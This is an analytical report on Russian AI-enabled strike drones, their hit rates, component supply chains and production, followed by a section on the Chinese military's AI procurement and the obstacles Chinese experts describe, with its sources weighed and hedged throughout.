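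According to later coverage, Ukraine had already found similar wreckage before 6 July, with a camera and a computer but no antenna. In November, Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reported the same family of Nvidia computers in several kinds of Russian strike weapon. This supports the claim that Russia puts AI hardware in many weapons, but it doesn't show that all of them choose their own targets.

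The parts in these Molniyas closely resemble those in later V2Us. Russia may therefore be moving self-targeting from a specialised drone to one it already builds in large numbers. If the tests succeed, factories would only need to add a computer and software to the existing Molniya. Russia would also need fewer pilots, who have become prime targets for both armies.

The tests had not clearly succeeded by July. The drone in the best-documented attack missed, and Kramer doesn't report how many of the others hit their targets.

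### Shahed-type drones and the strikes of late 2026

Shahed-type drones are long-range weapons of Iranian design that Russia uses mainly against cities and infrastructure far behind the front. In one upgraded version, Ukrainian military intelligence found a signal-processing unit built around an Nvidia Jetson computer, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*. The flight controller, power supply and navigation system were unchanged. Ukrainian specialists believe the computer lets the drone recognise targets and guide itself in the final approach.

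This is weaker evidence than investigators have for the late V2Us. The upgraded drone can also stream video, which would help a remote operator, so the same hardware could suit a drone that is remotely piloted, autonomous or capable of both. Investigators could settle the question by examining the computer's code, as the Ukrainian investigators did in Zaporizhzhia, but the intelligence service has reported only what it believes the hardware is for.

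In one of the newest reports, Kryzhanivska writes that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. She cites research by the Ukrainian outlet AIN and the investigative group Molfar, who trace the technology back to 2023. According to their research, Russia now has drones and cruise missiles that can navigate without satellites, and some designs can also find, select and strike a target without an operator. Only this last ability makes a weapon autonomous in the sense used here. Kryzhanivska doesn't say whether the drones that hit Kyiv had it.

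Russia has also begun sending jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight, when air defences can see them more easily. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin counted roughly 60 to 65 in 48 hours. He argues that Russia is using the city as a test range, where cameras get a clear view and residents post footage showing what each drone hit. The timing fits his explanation because optical guidance works better by day, but daytime raids also frighten people and disrupt work, and Luzghin himself lists psychological pressure among their purposes. Finding target-recognition code in the wreckage would make his case much stronger.

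### Command software and the battlefield database

Russia's most useful military software may be on the ground. CSIS reports that Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces, says drones now carry out up to 80 percent of fire missions, so the army gains a lot from passing drone footage quickly to whoever can shoot. Glaz/Groza passes it to artillery units. Civilian engineers and volunteers built much of this kind of software, and frontline units used it before the ministry had a comparable system.

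Since the early 2000s, the ministry has also been working on a much larger project, a single automated system to connect every headquarters, sensor and weapon. It wrote detailed technical standards and moved its computers from Windows to Astra Linux, a Russian operating system. But much of the work went to Soviet-era institutes that are better at designing missiles than software. These institutes still gather requirements from future users largely through paper questionnaires, and several organisations hold overlapping and inconsistent data.

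The war pushed Russia towards smaller programs for particular tasks. Svod, a system the defence minister announced in August 2025, is an attempt to bring frontline information back together. Developers had worked on it since 2024, and the ministry planned field trials that autumn, followed by use in all operational units. Official announcements about earlier systems proved unreliable, so CSIS suggests judging Svod by whether Russian units start to decide faster and coordinate better, a standard it has not yet met.

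Russia's effort to collect combat data in one place is more important for AI. In 2025 the Russian military began systematically gathering drone video, operators' control data and strike results. It also gives each pilot a unique identifier and records how they perform. Commanders can use the data to compare pilots and tactics, and developers can use it to train recognition software.

Videos of attacks are much more useful for training when they come with a record of what the target was and whether the drone hit it. Russia launches thousands of drones a week, so even a partial record would soon contain many examples. But the ministry has been poor at combining data from different organisations. CSIS describes the collection as still emerging, and it is too early to credit Russia with a working national database.

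AI plays a limited part in all of this. Under Russian doctrine, AI processes sensor data and makes forecasts for commanders, while people make the decisions. The military rates its progress as far greater in processing sensor data than in forecasting.

### Hit rates, errors and losses

Ukraine publishes many figures for drones it has stopped, meaning shot down or jammed. The table covers three recent weeks. Its figures for other long-range drones are the rounded weekly totals minus the jet-powered Shaheds.

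| Period in 2026 | Drones | Launched | Stopped | Share stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October–4 November | Molniya and Lancet | 7,947 | 7,225 | 91% | Вакаренко |
| 22–28 November | Jet-powered Shahed | 1,126 | 871 | 77% | h.ua |
| 22–28 November | Other long-range drones, including decoys | about 800 | about 730 | 91% | h.ua |
| 28 November–4 December | All long-range drones, including decoys | over 1,750 | over 1,400 | 82% | General Staff |

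h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) gives the late November figures, and Ukraine's General Staff published those for the following week. About 720 Molniyas and Lancets got past Ukrainian defences in the week to 4 November, or roughly 100 a day. None of the counts shows how many of the remaining drones hit their targets rather than crashing or missing.

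Jet-powered Shaheds made up nearly 60 percent of long-range launches in late November but about four-fifths of the drones that got through. Speed is the obvious explanation, because a faster drone gives defenders less time to react. The other launches also included decoys, which makes the comparison less reliable. Some Shaheds carry Nvidia computers, but the difference cannot be credited to AI from these figures because they do not separate drones with AI from those without it.

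Ukrainian totals also depend on who is counting. The defence ministry reported more than 260,000 engagements against Russian drones from the start of 2026 to 11 August, or about 1,170 a day. The General Staff claimed 1,835 Russian drones in a single day. UK Defence Journal's *Ukraine says 260,000 Russian drones neutralised this year* (2026) warns that the numbers come from different reporting systems and are not equivalent. Both systems rely on reports from units that get credit for successful defence, so the totals may be too high.

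Russia's own claims don't provide the missing data. Ishtuganov says that Russian forces strike roughly 300 targets a day. If drones account for 80 percent of those, they hit about 240. But he doesn't say how many drones Russia launches to hit that many, whether a near miss counts, or how many of the drones carry AI.

Useful hit rates would come from similar drones attacking similar targets, some with the software on and some with it off. An error rate would also have to count attacks on the wrong object. Neither Bondar's case studies nor the investigation in Zaporizhzhia includes such figures. Russia's new data collection could supply them, since it links each pilot's flights to strike results, but Russia has little reason to publish them. Until someone publishes such figures, claims that AI has made Russian drones several times more accurate, or has made no difference, are guesses.

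### How Russia compares with Ukraine

Ukraine is the best available comparison for Russia, because the two countries fight on the same front and face similar jamming. They seem to be at roughly the same stage in drone autonomy. Both already use terminal guidance and are testing drones that choose their own targets.

Ukraine may have been first to kill people with such a weapon. A Ukrainian manufacturer says that it sent ten autonomous quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut in 2024 with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises a *New Scientist* report, describes the mission as a one-off. The claim comes from the manufacturer, which has an interest in being first.

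More recently, Ukraine has tested self-targeting systems in Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Nobody had reported deaths from those tests by late August 2026. Public evidence suggests that Russia has used autonomous weapons more often. Ukraine intercepted V2Us without radios over at least two months and says the Zaporizhzhia tests had run since May. But this evidence is lopsided, because Ukraine takes apart Russian drones and publishes what it finds, while most public information about Ukrainian drones comes from Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, who can choose what to reveal.

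Ukraine's advantage is clearer in software for managing drones, where Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that Russia was behind. Russia has since expanded Glaz/Groza and announced Svod, so the gap may have narrowed, but no comparable estimate from late 2026 shows by how much.

Some of Russia's biggest recent gains came from better crews. In August 2024 the defence ministry created Rubicon, an elite drone unit that also trains other units. Ukrainian soldiers reported that wherever it appeared, Russian pilots abruptly began to coordinate better, shoot down more of Ukraine's heavy bomber drones and hunt the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drone crews rely on. Skilled crews can do all of this with ordinary drones, so outsiders cannot assume that AI is the cause when Russian attacks improve.

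## Can Russia keep producing and improving these systems?

Russia launches thousands of drones with terminal guidance every week and builds them with electronics it cannot make at home. Its record since 2022 suggests it can keep doing this for years, as long as China keeps selling it parts. The outlook is much worse for anything that needs large numbers of advanced chips.

### Whose parts are in the drones?

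Bondar used Ukraine's War Sanctions database, which in January 2026 listed more than 5,350 electronic parts from Russian weapons. She picked out the 705 drone parts that AI software needs in order to run: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. American companies accounted for 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors. Swiss companies came second in processors, with more than a fifth. China accounted for less than 9 percent of the 705 parts.

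Other reports suggest China is far more important. According to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026), Bloomberg found that nearly 90 percent of the sanctioned technology Russia obtains comes from China, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Bondar cites a teardown of the V2U showing that most of its parts came from Chinese factories.

These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Bondar sorts parts by the location of the maker's headquarters, which is a poor guide to where they were made. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips in California and pays companies in Asia to manufacture them. Bloomberg's figure seems to count where Russia obtained the technology. If a trader in Hong Kong ships an American chip to Moscow, Bondar would count it as American, while Bloomberg would probably count it as Chinese. Bondar also calls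 China the main channel for Western chips, because direct exports to Russia fell sharply after 2022 while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose.

The type of part also matters. Bondar's 705 parts don't include motors, batteries, engines or airframes, many of which Russia buys from China. The V2U has an American Nvidia module on a circuit board from the Chinese company Leetop, and its motors and batteries are also Chinese.

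| What is counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Processors, memory and sensors in drones, by the maker's headquarters | More than half American, under 9% Chinese | Bondar |
| Sanctioned technology, by the country Russia got it from | Nearly 90% from China | Bloomberg, in The Moscow Times |
| All parts of the V2U, by place of manufacture | Mostly Chinese | Teardown cited by Bondar |

The database also doesn't show how many drones carried each part, so its percentages are a better measure of the variety of electronics in Russian drones than of the quantity Russia uses.

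### Why ordinary chips are hard to block

Most of these parts are commercial electronics with many civilian uses. Some of the Nvidia computers in the database, including one from a V2U, are developer kits, which Nvidia sells to engineers for building prototypes. A manufacturer can refuse to sell to Russia, but it has little control over a part once a distributor has resold it.

Russia also needs far fewer foreign components for its drones than carmakers and phone makers buy. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, said that the Shaheds Ukraine had examined each contained just under 100 foreign components, according to NV's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026). Even 3,000 such drones a month would need fewer than 300,000.

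Suppliers can disappear before governments can sanction them. Vlasiuk said some are "one-time" companies. NV also cites a Wall Street Journal report that a network in the Maldives helped Russia evade sanctions through one airport, in deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Larger equipment also reaches Russia. Bondar cites 2024 reports that India had become Russia's second-largest supplier of restricted technology, after China. The shipments included servers with $300 million worth of Nvidia and other advanced chips, some sent by a drug company. Indian law allowed these exports, though the United States has since sanctioned some firms involved.

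SIPRI found that sanctions have still raised prices, which matters more for cheap drones. An extra $300 for electronics adds less than 1% to the cost of a $50,000 Lancet, but it would double the cost of the first Molniya. This may be one reason Russia puts simple guidance in every Molniya but Nvidia computers in only some.

The effects of sanctions on delay and quality are harder to measure. Bondar thinks sanctions hurt companies such as Kronshtadt most, because these companies depend on foreign parts and take years to develop a product. Ukrainian specialists who took apart several of Kronshtadt's Orion drones found that the components changed over time but the technical standard stayed about the same. That is consistent with Russia finding adequate substitutes, although engineers have to spend time testing each one.

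### What if China stopped selling?

On 18 November 2026 China began requiring export licences for certain drone engines, radio modules, speed controllers and electric motors. Russia uses some of these engine types in Shaheds. The Moscow Times reports that Vlasiuk thanked China but said the rules still did not cover some critical parts.

The rules still allow exports. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said that applications meeting the requirements would be approved, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, reports that China also made it easier to export some products that civilians now use widely. The effect on Russia will depend on how strictly officials check who the final buyer is, and it is too early to tell after less than three weeks.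 China's earlier record gives little reason to expect a large effect. Bellini (2026), in *Chinese dual-use electronics are helping Iran and Russia build deadlier drones*, reported in September that Chinese engines and electronics were still reaching Russian weapons programmes despite American sanctions.

A complete Chinese cut-off would probably damage Russia more than Western sanctions have so far, because Russia would lose motors, batteries, engines, materials such as carbon fibre, and its main route for Western chips all at once. *China says it didn't start the war* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-owned company shipped 46 tons of carbon fibre to a sanctioned Russian plant, enough for about 1,300 attack drones. At the highest estimate of Russian output, that is less than two weeks' production of jet-powered drones.

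Stockpiles would give Russia a little time. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* reports a reserve of about 10,000 piston-engine drones, which would last about five weeks at late November's rate of long-range launches. India and Iran could supply some parts, though probably far fewer than China does.

China has good reasons not to cut off Russia's supply of components. Hood reports in *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* that Ukraine also relies on critical Chinese components and needed a waiver from EU procurement rules to keep buying them. A general ban would therefore hurt both armies, and a ban aimed only at Russia would damage one of Beijing's closest partnerships. Partial restrictions that China can tighten or relax seem more likely.

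### How many drones does Russia make?

Russia's best-known official target, from a draft strategy for unmanned aviation, is to produce 130,000 drones a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035. The draft also calls for Russian companies to meet at least three-quarters of national demand by 2030. Bondar describes these as large drones. The target cannot include the small drones used at the front, because Russia already makes many more of those. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, put the output of small tactical drones at up to 2 million in 2025.

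Most of what outsiders know about Russia's wartime plans comes from Ukraine. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia ordered more than 100,000 drones for 2026. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russian internal documents show plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). That is about 6 percent of SIPRI's estimate of Russia's total military spending in 2025.

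Leaked documents from Rosatom, the state nuclear company, describe a carbon fibre plant that could provide bodies for 28,000 more Shahed-type drones a year by 2029. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that this would raise output by 78 percent, which implies existing output of about 36,000 a year.

Ukrainian intelligence said in August that Russia was making about 3,000 jet-powered drones a month, more than its output of the older piston-engine type, according to UNN's *Производство реактивных «шахедов» в рф превысило выпуск обычных «Гераней-2»* (2026), but UNITED24 Media puts the figure at 2,000.

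Russia launched 1,400 jet-powered drones between early June and mid-August 2026, compared with 180 in all of 2025, according to Daily News' *Виробництво реактивних "шахедів" у рф перевищило випуск звичайних "Герань-2"* (2026). That is about 560 a month, which is below the production estimates, so either the estimates were too high or Russia was saving drones for later. The 1,126 launches in one week of late November make stockpiling more likely, because producing 3,000 drones a month would supply only about 700 a week. Output may also have grown since August.

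Total long-range launches in late November and early December ran at an annual rate of 90,000 to 100,000. That rate makes the reported order for more than 100,000 drones believable, though the launches include decoys and the sample covers only two weeks.

| Type of drone | Plans and targets | Estimated output | Counted launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tactical drones | n/a | Up to 2 million in 2025 | n/a |
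| Molniya and Lancet | n/a | n/a | About 2,600 in September 2025 (Molniya-2 and Lancet only); 7,947 in the week to 4 November 2026 |
| Jet-powered Shahed types | $12bn in 2027, shared with loitering munitions | 2,000–3,000 a month in 2026 | 180 in 2025; 1,126 in the week of 22–28 November 2026 |
| Other long-range drones | n/a | Under 3,000 a month of the main piston-engine type in August 2026 | About 800 in the same November week, including decoys |
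| Large drones, civilian and military | 130,000 a year by 2030 | n/a | n/a |

Comparable figures for 2024 are scarce, partly because the Molniya had only just reached the front and jet-powered drones were still experimental.

### From a garage to the whole army

Once the volunteers' Molniya had proved itself at the front, the state put a company called Sudoplatov in charge of mass-producing it. Hundreds of other garage projects never got such support. This costs the state little because volunteers pay for most of the failures. Andrei Belousov, the defence minister, has said he is fully satisfied with "garage-level development and assembly".

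Private drone schools spread the new designs and the skills to use them. Bondar describes Project Archangel, which the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded in 2022. It has opened training centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine, and thousands of people have taken its courses, which typically last two to three months. Some contract soldiers get just three weeks of training in total before they fight. The schools add new equipment to their lessons quickly, and engineers learn from the trainees what doesn't work. In August 2025 Archangel agreed to help the arms maker Kalashnikov pick designs by independent developers for mass production.

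The defence ministry copied this model when it created Rubicon, taking in experienced volunteer units instead of training new ones from nothing. It also had Rubicon's pilots work as instructors. They travel to a part of the front, fight there and set up a local drone school, which is probably why Ukrainian soldiers noticed sudden improvements wherever Rubicon arrived. Sokolov compares the unit to a startup because it uses commercial technology without the army's normal bureaucracy.

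Russia is now making these methods permanent. In 2025 it formally established the Unmanned Systems Forces, a military branch led by Rubicon. These forces may get their own academy as early as 2027. The Voin Centre, a state youth organisation with more than 20 regional branches, teaches schoolchildren and students to fly drones and planned to start a training track for military operators in 2026.

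The U.S. Army disagrees in part, describing Russian military culture as resistant to innovation from below. RUSI's *Struggling, Not Crumbling*, a 2023 commentary from a British defence think tank, likewise found that the army was very conservative and adapting slowly. Bondar's account is more convincing for drones, because she follows particular designs from the workshop to mass production. The older criticism still fits the ministry's large command systems.

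### How long does a new design last?

The U.S. Army expects any battlefield advantage from AI to be "fleeting", because opponents watch, copy and find countermeasures. Russia can change a drone's electronics within months, as it did when it removed the V2U's modem.

New airframes take longer. Russia needed about two and a half years to get from experimental jet-powered drones to 3,000 a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*. The much simpler Molniya reached more than 2,000 launches a month about 16 months after its use was first reported. These timelines measure how quickly Russia can change a design, but not how long each change keeps working against Ukrainian defences.

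Ukraine is increasing its drone supply too. Its procurement agency ordered 5.5 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). Russia could make more and better drones each year and still fall behind Ukraine.

### What could slow Russia down

Russia is more constrained by a shortage of engineers than of people to fly drones. It expects to need nearly a million drone specialists by 2030, but most of them are operators and technicians, whom schools can train fairly quickly. Experienced programmers take years to replace, and many left after 2022. Sokolov sees the army's recruitment of teenagers as one response. In November 2025 the defence ministry held its first "All-Army AI Festival" at a military school, where cadets showed projects such as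 a program that searches Telegram for terrorist threats. Those cadets will not fill senior engineering jobs for a long time.

A shortage of good machine tools would affect some weapons much more than others. Workshops can build a Molniya with simple equipment, but jet engines and chips need precise machinery. Russia imports some industrial machinery from India. RUSI listed poor quality control and low productivity among the defence industry's long-standing problems, but also reported that Russia had doubled its missile and tank production since before the invasion. In August 2026 Ukraine's deputy military intelligence chief still thought missile production was on schedule, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's missile plan is on track*. These problems have evidently not stopped production growing, though they may make it more expensive.

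Ukrainian strikes increasingly threaten Russian factories. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and wants to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Shahed production is the most exposed because much of it is in Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. Even so, Zoria (2026) reported in *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* that satellite images showed five new production halls there in September. A second factory, in Izhevsk, assembles the same drones. Small workshops are harder to find and easier to replace than either site.

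The Kremlin's tighter control of AI policy could also slow the work, but the effects are still uncertain. In February 2026 President Vladimir Putin created a commission on AI that includes the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. A draft law published in March would require companies to develop, train and run certain AI systems inside Russia and involve the security services in certifying them. If adopted, it would take effect in September 2027.

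The draft law exempts defence, but stricter civilian rules could still slow drone developers such as ZALA Aero, whose weapons benefit from its civilian software. The requirement for domestic systems is also hard to reconcile with Russia's habit of adapting foreign models. However, a commission with this much authority could direct money and computing power to military projects faster than separate ministries could.

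### Which abilities can Russia keep up?

Those who expect Russia to continue for years can point out that it has expanded production under sanctions, after losing many specialists and while Ukraine was striking its factories. Its cheapest drones use parts that many companies sell, and it no longer depends on volunteers alone to train pilots. This argument is strongest for terminal guidance and for software such as Glaz/Groza, which needs few scarce parts. If one supplier disappeared, Russia would probably face higher prices and months of disruption. Only a strict Chinese cut-off of supplies would threaten production of the drones themselves.

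The opposing argument is that Russia does not control the supply of advanced chips or the main route by which they arrive. Its own chip industry is far behind, and Sokolov argues that Russia cannot scale up smuggled hardware enough to compete in AI. The argument is convincing for systems that run in data centres, such as large language models and software that forecasts the course of a battle. It also applies partly to jet-powered drones, because they depend on imported components and a few large factories.

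Autonomous weapons fall between the two. Russia has working software and a cheap airframe in mass production, but its self-targeting drones have so far relied on Nvidia computers. At the launch rate of early November, putting one in every Molniya and Lancet would take more than 400,000 a year. Russia can evidently smuggle enough for tests, but there is no public evidence that it can get hundreds of thousands. Simpler processors can also run recognition software, though usually more slowly or less accurately. If Ukraine starts to find self-targeting drones with cheap, common chips, that will mean the shortage of Nvidia computers is no longer much of an obstacle.

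## What is the Chinese military buying, and what holds it back?

China makes most of the drone parts that Russia has to import, but it lacks Russia's extensive combat experience with AI because it has not fought a war for decades. Its military is buying AI through many small experiments, mostly to find targets and help commanders make decisions. To turn these experiments into sustained capability, it needs combat data, honest testing and officers who can act on the software's output, and it is short of all three.

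### What the PLA wants AI for

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping phases. Mechanisation supplies modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and informatisation links them through data networks. The third, intelligentization, prepares for what the PLA calls intelligentized warfare, in which weapons, command and planning all rely on AI.

The PLA's main operational concept, multi-domain precision warfare, involves gathering data from satellites, ships, aircraft and radar, using AI to find weak points in the enemy's forces, such as a communications hub, and striking them quickly. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports that the PLA is still developing the theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare. The PLA's doctrine also changes slowly. The current generation, which began with a trial document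 in 2020, replaced one from 1999, and PLA leaders have complained that they cannot make rolling updates. Slow updates are a handicap with AI because units may need to change how they use the software every few months.

Probasco and colleagues collected tenders that show in more detail what the PLA wants. They used keyword searches and a language model to find more than 9,000 requests, then read a large subset on command, intelligence and targeting. Most of the targeting requests were for software to find, identify and track objects, and only a few were for software to assess damage after a strike.

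Many of the PLA's requests are meant to counter American strengths. The PLA wants software that recognises submarines from underwater sound, because American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could be important in a war over Taiwan. It also wants to track ships by combining data from different sensors, and to calculate the orbits of foreign satellites more precisely. One request was for a system that controls more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

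The PLA also asked for decision-support systems that would predict unrest abroad, plan responses to world events and match incoming intelligence to targets. Many armed forces want such tools, but the PLA wants them partly because its leaders doubt their own officers' judgement.

Other requests have little to do with fighting the United States. One was for more than 1,000 security cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another was for software to check phones for signs of gambling, possibly by soldiers. A third was for a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of people.

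### How much the requests prove

A request is evidence that the PLA wants a system, not that it has one that works. Many of these requests gave the supplier only three to six months. A company can adapt existing software in that time, but it would struggle to build a new targeting system and test it against jamming and deception. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may not expect every project to succeed.

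The researchers also define AI broadly enough to include virtual reality, data storage and smart manufacturing, and they usually included doubtful cases. In some of the space requests, "algorithm" may mean only ordinary orbital calculations, and the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object that a camera detects. Outsiders cannot easily check the researchers' reading, because the documents are no longer online and the researchers do not cite individual ones, which they consider sensitive. The collection is good evidence of the range of the PLA's interests, but the 9,000 figure is weak evidence of how much military AI China has.

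The same three researchers drew a stronger conclusion in their March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, writing that "the PLA is delivering" and citing its development of drone swarms that can find, track and attack targets together. They argued that many cheap experiments will add up to real improvements, that China's civilian industry is good at refining products quickly, and that the PLA will learn even from systems that fail. CSET therefore expects the gap between the American and Chinese militaries to stay narrow.

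Their own February study doesn't support the word "delivering". In it they wrote that they could not tell how successfully the PLA was adopting these technologies and had no information on how well the systems performed. The article covers three years of documents instead of two, but these are still procurement requests. There is good evidence that the PLA is experimenting quickly and widely. The claim that failures will speed up its learning is plausible only if units report them honestly.

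A more recent claim has a similar problem. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) describes a November report in which two US House committees said the PLA uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber training. But the cited procurement records show only that the PLA sought servers able to run those models. The committees also reported that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the headquarters of Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, most recently in August, but nobody has disclosed what they discussed.

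### Who supplies the PLA?

Contract awards are somewhat better evidence than requests, because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian companies and universities to modernise its armed forces. The table covers the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts. Its dollar figures leave out contracts with no published price.

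| Type of supplier | Number of suppliers | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | n/a | $242.9m | $747,340 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8m | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | n/a | $43.4m | $161,438 |

State-owned companies won most of the money, but companies that report no state ownership won the most contracts. Some of these apparently private companies probably have hidden or informal ties to the state. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010, so the PLA is finding new suppliers, but it still gives its larger contracts to the old ones.

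The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won the most contracts, 92, just ahead of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of radars and military electronics, with 90. The leading company outside the state sector was iFlytek Digital, which won 20, including one for translating speech and another for a decision-support system. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian university, won 14 public AI contracts in the two years. These contracts covered tracking fast-moving targets, designing underwater drones and making swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

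Private companies can also supply finished weapons. Defense One (2025) reports that Tengden sold the PLA the TB-001, a large drone similar to the American Reaper. This was one of the first known cases of a private company supplying the PLA with a complete military system. Other products have both civilian and military uses. For example, software that helps fishing boats use sea robots could also help China's maritime militia coordinate a blockade.

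The contracts with published prices add up to $535.5 million over two years. That is less than a tenth of 1 percent of SIPRI's estimate of China's military spending, so the PLA almost certainly buys much of its AI through classified contracts or as part of larger weapons. The number of public awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent. (McFaul and colleagues give 16 percent, which looks like an arithmetic slip.)

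Many requests require a bidder to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out new start-ups. The PLA can get around this in some cases by asking established suppliers to install a newer company's model. For example, it has asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded only in 2023. The PLA can run such open-weight models on isolated networks, though its requests show it still wants American chips.

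### What Chinese experts said was wrong

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the other authors worked at civilian universities or gave no affiliation.

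Many of the authors thought AI gave China a rare chance to overtake the United States militarily, but worried that the PLA was still behind. The table compares their main complaints with later evidence.

| Obstacle in 2020–22 | What has changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good military data, and weak sensors | China has many more reconnaissance satellites, and the PLA is buying software to combine their data with other sources | The PLA still lacks many of the images and radar signatures needed for training, and data from combat |
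| Weak standards and testing | The PLA is running many short trials and building units that imitate American forces in exercises | False reports and training records can hide failures |
| Networks that might fail in a major war | In 2024 the PLA created a force to run its networks, and China began launching two large groups of communications satellites | No opponent has tried to jam or destroy these networks in a war |
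| AI that commanders cannot trust | The PLA is asking for more decision-support systems | There is no public evidence that the systems are more reliable |
| Staff | The PLA is putting more emphasis on technical education and recruitment | Purges have removed experienced commanders |

Sensors have probably improved the most. The Pentagon counted more than 359 Chinese reconnaissance satellites in January 2024, over three times as many as in 2018. It also counted more than 500 satellites "capable" of reconnaissance at the end of 2024. China launched only 67 that year, so the two counts must use different definitions. By either count, China can collect far more images of ships and bases than it could when the articles appeared.

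More satellites give the PLA only part of the data it needs. They can photograph an American destroyer in peacetime, but its crew will behave differently in a war and may switch off radars, use decoys and jam Chinese sensors. Russia can train its software on thousands of recorded attacks, while the PLA has to rely on exercises and simulations. CSET's 2026 article lists missing data among the PLA's remaining hurdles, which suggests this complaint from 2020–22 is still valid.

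There is less evidence about staffing. Some of the 59 articles mentioned workforce problems, but Bresnick did not analyse those problems. The Pentagon reports that the PLA wants to improve its technical skills through education and recruitment, but this does not show that it has enough trained people.

Bresnick seems more impressed by China's progress than he used to be. CSET's *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024) summarises his December 2024 article as finding both heavy investment and significant challenges. He sounds more alarmed in the *Foreign Affairs* article he co-wrote fourteen months later. He had read thousands of procurement documents for the later article, which is a good reason to take the PLA's effort more seriously, but the documents contain little evidence that the PLA had overcome the earlier obstacles.

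### Were the complaints candid?

Researchers everywhere have reason to describe problems that their own laboratories could solve with more funding. An engineer at a Chinese sensor company, for example, gains if the PLA decides it needs better sensors. Chinese authors also have reason to keep quiet, because openly criticizing the PLA can damage their careers and censors can remove their articles. These pressures distort the evidence in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger.

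Bresnick thinks the authors were unlikely to misrepresent the technology on purpose, because they were writing mainly for other Chinese experts who would know better. That is a fair argument against invention but a weaker one against exaggeration, since some of those experts may also influence funding. His method could add to the problem. Because authors might avoid direct criticism, he treated a recommendation to develop a technology as evidence that the PLA lacked it. This is probably right in some cases, but an author can also recommend improving something that already works well.

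In later tenders, the PLA asked for better data processing, resistance to jamming and ways to test equipment. This partly supports the researchers' account, since people with budgets evidently took similar complaints seriously. But the PLA would also have asked for these things if researchers had exaggerated the problems and persuaded it to fund solutions.

The complaints about trust in AI are more credible. Several authors warned that unreliable systems could kill civilians, hit friendly forces or start a war by mistake. Such warnings can help someone seeking money for safety research, but they are awkward for a company trying to sell the PLA an AI weapon now. They also conflict with the common view that Chinese strategists have no reservations about military AI.

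### China's factories

China's largest advantage in military AI is its ability to make cheap machines in enormous numbers. By most estimates, the Shenzhen company DJI alone makes at least 70 percent of the world's commercial drones. According to the International Energy Agency, China also produces more than three-quarters of the world's batteries and about 94 percent of the rare-earth magnets used in products such as small electric motors.

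China also leads in factory automation. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024, compared with about 68,000 in the EU and 34,000 in the United States. Chinese companies made 57 percent of the robots sold in China, or about 168,000, which is more than the EU and the United States together installed from all suppliers.

These are civilian figures, and China doesn't publish how many military drones it makes. But the war in Ukraine is strong evidence that civilian production can support military use. The Russian and Ukrainian armies, the two largest drone forces in combat, both depend on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, which China supplies while keeping its own consumers supplied. The Pentagon's Replicator Initiative, a program for cheap, expendable drones, aimed to buy thousands, which is as many Molniyas and Lancets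 as Russia launches in a week.

In a war, China could also stop selling parts to American and European drone makers. It could do this quickly because it already requires licences to export drone engines, motors and radio modules.

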